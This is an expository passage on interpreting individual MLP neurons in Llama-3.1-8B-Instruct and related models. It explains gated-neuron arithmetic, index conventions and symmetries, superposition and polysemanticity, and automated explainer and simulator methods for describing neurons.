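# Interpreting individual MLP neurons in large instruction-tuned language models

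## Neurons, activations and indices in a chat model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a large part of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, also called MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each MLP layer contains thousands of numbered units called neurons. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside trained networks, has long treated the neuron as a natural unit of study. A neuron has a fixed place in the network, anyone with the weights can measure its value, and researchers can try to describe which texts raise that value and how the neuron then affects the model's output.

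Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, has the fullest public record of this kind of any chat model. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides machine-written descriptions of all 458,752 MLP neurons in the model. With 8 billion parameters, the model is small compared with the frontier models of late 2026, but its neurons are the usual reference case, and most of the definitions below also apply to larger models of the same design.

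### From text to the residual stream

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

The model has 32 layers in sequence, and each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP then processes the vector at each position separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the bookkeeping as

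r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) the output of attention and m(i) the output of the MLP. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores determine the probabilities for the next token. Because attention never looks ahead, everything inside the model at a given token depends only on that token and the ones before it.

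Training on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training on instructions and suitable replies turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as a chatbot. The model receives a conversation as one sequence of tokens in a fixed format called the chat template, which uses special markers to separate the system message, the user's turns and the assistant's turns.

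The template affects activation measurements. Its markers are tokens like any others, so neurons have activations on them too, and Choi and colleagues found 109 neurons for which at least one candidate description mentioned a marker. The template also affects activations on ordinary text, since attention carries information from the opening of a conversation to everything after it. Choi and colleagues put the same 30-token opening before every 65-token excerpt of web text. The opening consisted of a short system message with two dates and the marker that starts a user's turn, so the model processed each excerpt as though a user had typed it. Without this opening, the same neuron may have different activations on the same excerpt.

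### The gated neuron

In older transformers such as GPT-2, an MLP neuron has one input vector. The neuron takes the dot product of that vector with the residual stream, a number that is large when the two point the same way, and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Liu, Wang and Li (2025) define neurons this way in *Distributed Specialization*, as the entries of the nonlinearity's output vector. Their experiments use GPT-2 and the Pythia models.

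Most newer models have gated MLPs, in which every neuron has a second input vector. The most common variant is SwiGLU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. A SwiGLU neuron has a gate vector w_gate, a second input vector w_up and an output vector w_down, each with 4,096 entries in Llama-3.1-8B. (Some papers write w_in for w_up and w_out for w_down.) Let x be the residual stream at one token, after a normalisation step that brings it to a standard size. The neuron then works as follows.

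1. The gate reading is g = w_gate · x.
2. The second reading is u = w_up · x.
3. The activation is a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)).
4. The neuron adds a × w_down to the residual stream.

Llama-3.1-8B has no bias terms, so the layer's output is exactly the sum of these contributions over all its neurons.

SiLU is a smooth switch. For large positive g it returns almost exactly g, and for large negative g almost exactly zero. In between it dips slightly below zero, reaching about −0.28 when g is near −1.28. Suppose the gate reading is 2 and the second reading is −3. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, and 1.76 × −3 gives an activation of about −5.28. Some neighbouring cases:

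| Gate reading g | Second reading u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| −6 | 3 | −0.01 | −0.04 |

A strong activation therefore needs a clearly positive gate reading, and its sign comes from the second reading. A positive activation adds the output vector to the residual stream, and a negative one subtracts it. The middle rows show a weaker effect. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that researchers often treat SiLU as if it were zero for all negative inputs, but they report neurons for which its small negative values clearly matter.

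A gated neuron can have strong activations of either sign, so each sign, or polarity, needs its own explanation. Choi and colleagues collected text excerpts for each neuron's most positive and most negative activations and described the two sets separately, which makes 917,504 polarities for the whole model. A neuron's two polarities are sometimes related. For example, one neuron takes its most negative values on texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and its most positive values on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". Many other neurons show no such clear opposition.

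Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, go further and count every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign. Their reason lies in the formula. When g is large, SiLU(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to the plain product g × u, and

g × u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4.

The first square grows when x lies along the sum of the two input vectors, and the second grows when x lies along their difference. So at high activation, each polarity responds to its own single direction, even though the neuron has two input vectors. The approximation fails at small activations, where SiLU is far from a straight line.

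### Layer, position, token

A neuron index such as L23/N8079 consists of a layer number and a position within that layer. Both count from zero. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, so layers run from 0 to 31 and positions from 0 to 14,335. The total is 32 × 14,336 = 458,752. Some software stores all the neurons in one long list and needs a single number, the flat index:

flat index = layer × 14,336 + position

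For L23/N8079, the flat number is 23 × 14,336 + 8,079 = 337,807. Dividing 337,807 by 14,336 gives back the layer, 23, with the neuron index, 8,079, as the remainder. The constant 14,336 is the width of this model's MLP layers, so the same flat number refers to a different neuron in a model with a different width. Arora and colleagues add a final sign for polarity, so L23/N8079− means the negative side of the neuron. The database description for that side is about the word "is" in statements of state capitals.

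These neurons contain most of the model's parameters. Each has three vectors of 4,096 weights, 12,288 in total, so the 458,752 neurons together account for about 5.6 billion of the model's roughly 8 billion parameters.

An index identifies a neuron, but specifying one of its activations also requires the input and the token position, because the neuron computes a new activation at every position. A 95-token excerpt of the kind Choi and colleagues used yields about 43.6 million activations across the model. Arora and colleagues therefore treat one neuron at two token positions as two separate items in their study of how particular answers arise.

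In mixture-of-experts models, each layer holds several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Position 8,079 exists in every expert that is wide enough, so an unambiguous index has to give the layer, expert and position. A neuron computes no value for tokens that the router doesn't send to its expert.

It is also necessary to state which vector was recorded, since an MLP layer has several. The activation a is an entry in the vector that enters the layer's last matrix, the down projection. The layer's output, which comes after the down projection, does not have one entry per neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B it has 4,096 entries, and each entry mixes contributions from all 14,336 neurons.

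Researchers often want a list of the indices that are active on a token. In a gated model, SiLU returns exactly zero only when the gate reading is exactly zero, so in practice nearly every neuron has a nonzero activation on nearly every token. Listing the active indices therefore requires a cutoff, and two lists for the same sentence can differ simply because they used different cutoffs. Shabalin and Piotrowski keep the strongest activations in each layer and recommend about 50 of them, which would be about one in 290 in a layer of 14,336 neurons. They apply the cutoff to each layer separately because typical magnitudes differ a great deal between layers in many models, and a single threshold for the whole network would fill the list with neurons from a few layers.

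### Numbers that resemble a neuron index

The residual stream has its own coordinates, numbered 0 to 4,095 in Llama-3.1-8B, and papers sometimes call these neurons too. Sweeney (2026) opens *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* with the question "which neuron is this?" and illustrates it with residual stream coordinates. This numbering is unrelated to that of the MLP neurons. Sweeney shuffled the residual coordinates of Llama-3.1-8B, randomly flipped the signs of some and adjusted the weights to match. The model's output scores changed by less than 0.0001, which is rounding error, and Sweeney proves that this operation leaves the MLP neurons' activations exactly unchanged.

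"Massive activations" also occur in residual coordinates, though the name could suggest MLP neurons. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) reports that a handful of entries in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the rest. In LLaMA2-7B they occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest reaches about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive activations appear abruptly after an early layer and stay nearly constant until close to the final layer.

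These values hardly depend on the input. When Sun and colleagues set the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear, mean accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. When they set them to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. The rest of the network thus relies on these values as constants, and they carry almost no information about the text. Neuron 1415 in a database of MLP neurons is an unrelated unit, so looking it up there would not help explain this effect.

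Neurons can also be confused with the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites a model's internal vectors as a few active units from a large dictionary. These units, usually called features, are numbered too, and Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing model internals, heads a feature's page with the word "index". Its entry for feature 1381 at layer 23, for example, gives the explanation "phrases that convey detailed descriptions and analyses" and lists "description" and "analysis" among the tokens the feature promotes. This feature has no connection with the neuron L23/N1381, and a second dictionary for the same layer would assign the number to something else. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B have 32,768 features, eight times the number of coordinates in the residual stream, so every valid neuron position is also a valid feature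 number.

### Different quantities under one index

Two studies of the same neuron may record different things about it. *Prox* gives separate names to the second reading u, the gate value SiLU(g) and their product. All three are vectors with the same length and numbering, and published work uses each of them, or the weights that produce them.

| Work | What it takes from neuron i |
|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues; Arora and colleagues | the full product SiLU(g) × u |
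| Shabalin and Piotrowski | the full product, split by sign into two features |
| Zhu and colleagues | the gate value SiLU(g) alone |
| Gerstner and Schütze | the weight vectors, above all w_up against w_down |
| Avrahamy and colleagues | the weight vectors w_gate and w_down |

*Soft Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counts a neuron as activated when its gate value is above zero, which happens exactly when the gate reading is positive. This rule can disagree with the full product in both directions. With a gate reading of 2 and a second reading of 0.01, the neuron counts as activated although its activation is only 0.018 and it contributes almost nothing. With readings of −1 and −3, it counts as inactive although its activation is 0.81. The rule also discards polarity, because the sign of a strong activation comes from the second reading, which the rule ignores.

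The gate value can still help identify which neurons matter for a task. Zhu and colleagues used it to select the 5% of neurons most associated with correct answers in an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Masking those neurons cut accuracy from 62.14% to 13.27%, while masking the same number of random neurons cut it to 41.89%. But this result doesn't justify applying their activation rates to studies that measure the product.

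Work on weights has the same ambiguity, since a gated neuron has two input vectors and "what the neuron detects" could refer to either. Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons mainly by the angle between w_up and the output vector, with w_gate as a second criterion. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) analyses w_gate for the input side because the gate value is mostly positive and so simpler to handle, and notes that the method applies equally to w_up. Gerstner and Schütze found that the two input vectors are close to perpendicular in many neurons. An account of one vector can therefore leave out much of what the other responds to.

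### What the number does not tell

The number 8,079 in L23/N8079 carries no information about the neuron. The layer's output is a sum with one term for each neuron, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum. Reordering a layer's neurons therefore doesn't change the model's answers, as long as each neuron keeps its own three weight vectors. In matrix form, this means applying the same permutation to the rows of the gate and up matrices and to the columns of the down matrix. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) states this as a proposition for SwiGLU and extends it to the other gated designs. Sweeney tested it on BERT, an older language model in which earlier research had identified "knowledge neurons" tied to particular facts. After the shuffle, the outputs of the feed-forward layers matched the originals to within 0.00004, but the published indices no longer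 identified the right neurons until Sweeney converted them to the new order.

Adjacent indices therefore don't indicate similar functions. L23/N8078 is no closer in function to L23/N8079 than any other neuron in that layer is. A shared index is also no evidence that neurons in two separately trained models are related. The layer number is meaningful, however, because layers run in a fixed order and layer 23 works on what layer 22 has produced.

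Gated neurons have a further freedom. Multiply w_up by any nonzero number c and divide w_down by the same c. The second reading becomes c × u, the activation becomes c × a, and the contribution to the residual stream becomes

(c × a) × (w_down / c) = a × w_down,

which is what it was before. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) gives the same identity in matrix form, with a separate factor for every neuron.

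Setting c = −1 swaps the polarities. The neuron with readings 2 and −3 now has readings 2 and 3, its activation is +5.28, and its output vector points the opposite way. Every text that used to produce a strong negative activation now produces a strong positive one, and the model behaves as before. If training had happened to end in this version, L23/N8079− would be labeled L23/N8079+. A minus sign in an index therefore does not mean that the neuron suppresses or negates anything. The effect of a polarity depends on both the sign and the output vector.

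Setting c = 10 changes the activation from −5.28 to −52.8 and divides the output vector by 10, so their product stays the same. The raw magnitude of an activation is therefore also a convention, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) shows for SwiGLU layers. An activation of 50 in one neuron does not necessarily have a larger effect than an activation of 5 in another.

The gate vector can't be rescaled or negated in this way, because SiLU is nonlinear. Doubling a gate reading of 2 gives SiLU(4) = 3.93, whereas twice SiLU(2) is 3.52. Negating it gives SiLU(−2) = −0.24, whereas an exact sign flip would need −1.76. Plain MLPs have even less freedom, because their only input vector passes through the nonlinearity. Sweeney proves that their neurons have no sign symmetry, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) excludes layers with GELU, the nonlinearity of GPT-2, from its list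 of rescalable pairs for the same reason. Polarity is therefore a convention in Llama but a property of the architecture in GPT-2, which matters when a method devised for one is applied to the other.

Only some measurements stay the same under all these changes. These include the contribution a × w_down, the effect of setting the neuron to zero or doubling its activation, and the product of an activation and its gradient, which many estimates of a neuron's importance use. The product stays the same because the gradient shrinks by the same factor by which the activation grows. For a single neuron, a positive c also preserves the ranking of texts from most to least activating and the correlation between real and predicted activations.

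Comparisons of raw activation size between neurons, including the list of the 50 strongest activations, are vulnerable to rescaling. If one neuron's w_up is multiplied by 1,000 and its w_down is divided by 1,000, that neuron will enter the list on most tokens, although the model still computes the same function. This matters less in practice because nobody rescales released models in this way. Training settles on particular scales, and *Same Function, Different Trajectory* finds that no standard training algorithm treats differently scaled copies of a model alike. Shabalin and Piotrowski also closely reproduced the predictions of Gemma 3 4B using layers reduced to their strongest activations, after training a linear correction. The scales that result from training are evidently related to importance, though no theorem guarantees this.

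These symmetries cause no trouble within one released set of weights. Everyone who downloads Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets the same numbering, signs and scales, so the label L23/N8079− means the same thing to all of them. The symmetries don't settle whether a number keeps its meaning when further training turns a base model into a chat model, so that has to be tested.

### Why the neuron basis is still special

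The numbering, sign and scale of the neurons are conventions, but the neurons can't be replaced by just any other set of 14,336 directions in the layer's hidden space. SiLU, the nonlinearity, acts on each coordinate separately, and the gate multiplies each coordinate by its own partner. Shuffling, flipping and rescaling the neurons keep the coordinates separate, but a rotation mixes them and changes what the layer computes.

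An example with two neurons shows that rotating the readings can change the layer's output. Neurons with gate readings of 3 and −3 and second readings of 1 and 1 have activations of 2.86 and −0.14. Rotating both pairs of readings by 45 degrees, as one would to describe the layer in a different basis, changes the gate readings to 0 and −4.24 and the second readings to 1.41 and 0. Both activations are then zero, so no adjustment of the output vectors can restore the original output.

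The residual stream depends less on its particular coordinates. Its normalisation step multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which ties the model to those coordinates to some degree. But Sweeney explains that these factors can be moved into the neighbouring weight matrices, after which rotating the whole stream doesn't change the model's function. An MLP layer doesn't allow this, because no matrix can absorb a SiLU.

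Arora and colleagues call a basis privileged when the architecture encourages features to line up with its axes in this way, a term they take from earlier work on transformer circuits. They offer this as a hypothesis to explain one of their results. Using the Llama 3.1 8B base model, they looked for the smallest set of units that accounts for the choice between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" and "are". The sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than the sets of coordinates from the MLP's output, even though the output has fewer coordinates. A single matrix multiplication turns the neuron activations into the output, so the difference must come from the basis in which each is expressed. The test covers four variants of one grammatical task, and it measures how few neurons suffice, not whether people can interpret them. An architecture that favours alignment with neurons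 does not limit each neuron to one feature, and many neurons respond to several apparently unrelated things.

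## Why one neuron responds to several unrelated things

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) treats features as properties of the input that most people would recognise, such as being written in French. What counts as one feature is partly a matter of judgement. For example, a neuron that tracked entropy would respond to both heat and the mixing of two gases, and would look polysemantic to anyone who had not studied thermodynamics.

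The early examples came from image models. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation in machine learning to a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues on "multifaceted" neurons. A year later, Olah and colleagues made it widely known by describing a neuron that responded to two types of animal faces and to car bodies.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva and colleagues made an early count of the text patterns that activate individual neurons. They treated each neuron as a memory cell whose input vector matches a pattern in the text and whose output vector encodes the tokens that tend to follow it. They took ten neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, collected the 25 passages that activated each neuron most, and asked human annotators to describe any recurring patterns. The annotators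 found about 3.6 patterns per neuron. This count may overstate the number of unrelated meanings, because two patterns in one neuron can be variants of the same thing. It also leaves out whatever a neuron responds to more weakly.

### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation. A language model could use an enormous number of features, most of which are sparse, meaning absent from nearly all tokens. For instance, few tokens refer to any particular person. According to the superposition hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. If the features outnumber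 the neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature.

Overlap has a cost, called interference: a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up traces of the others. To study when the cost is worth paying, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to squeeze a list x of n feature values into a shorter list h of m numbers and then restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

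Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance I_i.

Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σ I_i (1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ I_j (W_j · W_i)²

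where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In this linear version overlap never pays, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. The ReLU changes the balance. When a single feature is active, any negative interference it causes in the other outputs becomes zero and costs nothing.

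A network can therefore drop a feature, give it a dimension of its own, or let it overlap with others. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares these options for two features and a single hidden number. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the network stores one feature and drops the other, the expected squared error is p. It can also store the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, and read the two signs separately. This fails only when both features are present and cancel out, so the expected squared error is 2p². Overlap is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.01, it cuts the error from 0.01 to 0.0002.

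Trained networks behaved in line with this reasoning. Elhage and colleagues gave a network five features of unequal importance and two hidden numbers to represent them. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a phase in which some features overlap and the network drops others, even when every feature is equally important.

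### Three features in two neurons

Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features: baseball, chemistry and contract law. Place their directions at 120 degrees to each other, an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues found in their trained networks:

- baseball: (1, 0)
- chemistry: (−0.5, 0.87)
- law: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair gives the activations of neurons 1 and 2, in that order, when that feature alone is present at strength 1. If several features are present, their contributions add up. The score used to read a feature back is the dot product of its direction with the two activations. The table gives these scores before any threshold is applied.

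| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Baseball score | Chemistry score | Law score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chemistry | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Baseball and chemistry | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Baseball, with chemistry at strength 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.8 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| Chemistry and law | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
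| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 2 is positive for chemistry and negative for law, although the two subjects are not opposites. Neuron 1 is positive for baseball and negative for both chemistry and law, so its negative polarity is itself polysemantic. It is most negative when chemistry and law are both present. Someone who looked only at the most extreme texts might find pharmaceutical patents and describe that polarity as being about patents. On the same texts, neuron 2 is at zero, even though both of the features it responds to are present.

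In the first three rows, a threshold at zero removes all the interference because it sets the two negative scores to zero and leaves the correct feature at 1. The result is less accurate when two features are present. If baseball and chemistry are both at full strength, each is read as half strength, and if chemistry is only at 0.4, it is read as zero. When all three features are equally strong, the activations are the same as for a text that contains none of them, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, no method of reading the activations could tell the two cases apart.

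How much this matters depends on how sparse the features are. If each of the three features appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, then about 1% of the texts with at least one of them have more than one. If each appears in 30% of texts, the figure is about 33%.

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself. They divide the squared length of the feature's direction by the sum of the squared overlaps between it and every direction, including its own. For each feature in the triangle, this gives 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds of a dimension. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), Scherlis and colleagues describe training as dividing this same quantity among the features, with a total no larger than the number of dimensions.

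Packing directions more tightly requires a higher threshold. In a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a positive overlap of 0.31, so a threshold at zero doesn't remove the interference between them. Raising the threshold to 0.31 removes it, but also reduces a true score of 1 to 0.69. The trained networks partly offset this loss with longer feature vectors.

The example requires both positive and negative activations, which the gated neurons of Llama-3.1-8B have. The ungated neurons of GPT-2 never go below about −0.17, so their negative side can't carry a strong signal. The example also leaves out the nonlinearity, an important property of real neurons. Without it, rotating all three directions by 30 degrees would leave every score unchanged, even though neuron 1 would then be positive for baseball and negative for chemistry, and neuron 2 would be positive for both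 and negative for law.

Elhage and colleagues also applied a ReLU to the hidden numbers, which makes the neurons special directions. They trained 40 such neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present at least 30% of the time, every neuron represented a single feature. At 10% a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate levels some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic, and the monosemantic ones mostly represented the most important features. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron looks monosemantic at its strongest activations and polysemantic at weaker ones, as earlier researchers had reported in language models.

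### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition is one proposed explanation for polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Other causes can also produce polysemantic neurons.

The simplest alternative is that there are no more features than neurons, but the features don't line up with individual neurons. For example, two features in a layer of two neurons might have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons respond to both features. But the directions are perpendicular, so the features don't interfere, and both can be read exactly even when they occur together. A 45-degree rotation would give each feature its own coordinate.

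Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, studied a network with at least as many neurons as features, so every feature could have had its own neuron. Training began from random weights and included a penalty on activation size. Under that penalty, a feature's larger weights grow and its smaller ones shrink until only one neuron represents it, usually the one that happened to match it best at the start.

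Two features have a 1 in m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron, where m is the number of neurons. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training pushes one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and both features stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions involve opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. The experiments roughly matched the formula. In this account, too, a neuron's two polarities end up with unrelated meanings.

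The set-up favoured such accidents, because each training input contained exactly one feature, so sharing a neuron caused no errors. If the features had often occurred together, sharing would have caused errors that training could reduce by separating them. But *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides other evidence that the starting point matters. In its small networks, starting the neurons' biases at a negative value, with no activation penalty, produced neurons about as monosemantic as those in the best penalised network, and a lower loss.

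*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) mentions another possible cause, redundancy, which can develop when training includes random noise, such as switching off some neurons at each step. A network might also encode some features nonlinearly, so that no single direction corresponds to them. Some apparent polysemanticity comes from words that have several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of superposition confuse this with true polysemanticity when the inputs that activate a neuron share a word form. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may just be detecting the word.

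A list of the things each neuron responds to can't distinguish between these explanations, but other observations could:

- **Superposition** predicts that a single decoder can recover more features from a layer than the layer has neurons. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, that means more than 14,336.
- **Misalignment** predicts that some rotation of the activations gives every feature its own coordinate.
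- **Accident** predicts polysemantic neurons even in layers with room to spare. They should become rarer as the layer gets wider, and the features that share a neuron should change when training starts from different random weights.

The last prediction is less clear-cut, because superposition doesn't produce one fixed arrangement either. However, Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to be placed in opposite directions, so the data should make some pairings recur across training runs. Counting features is also difficult, because sparse autoencoders, which can have more units than the layer has neurons, can split one feature into several units. Shi and colleagues report that no one has measured how much each cause contributes in trained models.

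### Sparse probes in the Pythia models

Gurnee and colleagues looked for both dedicated neurons and superposition in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. These are base models with ungated neurons. The researchers trained sparse probes, simple classifiers that use at most k neurons to predict whether a feature is present. With k = 1, the probe identifies the neuron that best indicates the feature. If several neurons together do much better than any one of them, the feature may be spread across them. The study covered more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and facts about people.

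To study superposition, the researchers chose 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. They searched for neurons that responded to the full compound but not to either word in other combinations. Many single neurons met this criterion almost perfectly. On a much wider range of text, however, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model, at position 111 of layer 1, responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", so a researcher who read only those examples would have missed almost all the other phrases it responds to.

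Combining neurons resolved the ambiguity. In the 1-billion-parameter model, three neurons from one layer all responded to "social security" but otherwise had different triggers. Each had another trigger that could activate it more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. This kind of code suits two-word phrases because only one can end at a given token, so the model never has to represent two at once.

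The study also found neurons that appeared to have a single meaning, mostly in the middle layers. They responded to the general context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One was active on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting a single French neuron to zero raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average but barely changed it on other text. In the largest model, with about 524,000 neurons, removing one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%.

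Neither finding is conclusive. The French neuron also responded to French names in English text, and the researchers stress that no sample can rule out another, very rare trigger. The evidence for shared codes is inconclusive because a probe that needs several neurons may have found a composite feature instead of superposition. For instance, three monosemantic neurons could represent a living female footballer, one each for being alive, female and a footballer. This objection is weaker for the compound words, because there the researchers had seen the individual neurons respond to unrelated phrases. Even so, 21 compound words don't show that a whole layer represents more features than it has neurons.

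### From toy models to a chat model

A toy model can show under what conditions ordinary training produces superposition, because researchers choose its features and can check each one against the weights. Nobody has such a list of features for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so researchers can only compare the toy model's predictions with what they observe in large models. Elhage and colleagues expected the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the triangles and pentagons. They also reasoned that neurons in early layers should be especially polysemantic if those layers distinguish between many rare meanings of the same token.

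Gurnee and colleagues later found signs of this in the weights of the Pythia models. In theory, a neuron that takes part in a shared code should have large input weights and a strongly negative bias, which filters out weak interference. They found this combination much more often in the first quarter of the layers. The test doesn't apply directly to Llama-3.1-8B because its MLP layers have no biases, so its neurons would have to filter interference in some other way, perhaps through the gate.

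Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments showing that the task and the loss function also affect what a toy model learns. In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and concluded from the low loss that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the low loss to an unintended mixing of the features in the training target, and the network lost this advantage when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the clean version of the task. With squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. With the fourth power of the error, which weights large mistakes more heavily, it spread each feature over five to seven neurons, and each neuron handled 10 to 12 features. Language models are trained with a different loss,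 based on the probability they give to the next token, so the number of features per neuron in a toy model can't be used to estimate the number in a chat model.

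## Describing neurons from the texts that activate them

To work out what a neuron does, researchers usually start with its exemplars, the text excerpts on which its activation is most strongly positive or negative, and look for what those excerpts have in common. An expert who did this for Choi and colleagues described one polarity (positive or negative) of each of 100 neurons, taking about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that pace, describing all 917,504 polarities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two per neuron, would take about 55,000 hours. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used language models to read the exemplars and to write and check the descriptions.

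### The explainer and the simulator

The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023), which used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of a much older model, GPT-2 XL. An explainer writes descriptions of neurons in the model being studied, called the subject model, and a simulator predicts the neurons' activations from those descriptions.

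1. Run a large collection of text through the subject model and keep the excerpts on which each neuron is most active.
2. Show some of these excerpts to the explainer, with the activations marked, and ask for a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the simulator the description and some other excerpts without their activations, and have it predict the activation at every token on a scale from 0 to 10.
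4. Compute the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

Step 3 makes the description testable. The simulator isn't given the neuron's activations on the new excerpts, so it has to predict them from the description and its own knowledge of language. A description that fits only the excerpts in the explainer's prompt will lead to poor predictions on the new ones.

A language model outputs probabilities for the next token, so the simulator's answer has to be converted into a number. Bills and colleagues took the probabilities of the tokens "0" to "10" and computed the average:

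s = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 10 × P(10)

If the simulator gives a probability of 0.5 to "8", 0.3 to "9" and 0.2 to "10", the predicted activation is 8.7.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two series of numbers. Let a_t be the real activation at token t, s_t the predicted one, and ā and s̄ their averages. Then

r = Σ (a_t − ā)(s_t − s̄) / √( Σ (a_t − ā)² × Σ (s_t − s̄)² )

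A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and a score near 0 means the two are almost unrelated.

The table below shows made-up activations for the sentence "Submissions are due September 1st", along with the predictions a simulator might make from two rival descriptions.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "deadlines for submissions" | Predicted from "names of months" |
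|---|---|---|---|
| Sub | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| missions | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| are | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| due | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| September | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| (space) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| st | 2 | 2 | 0 |

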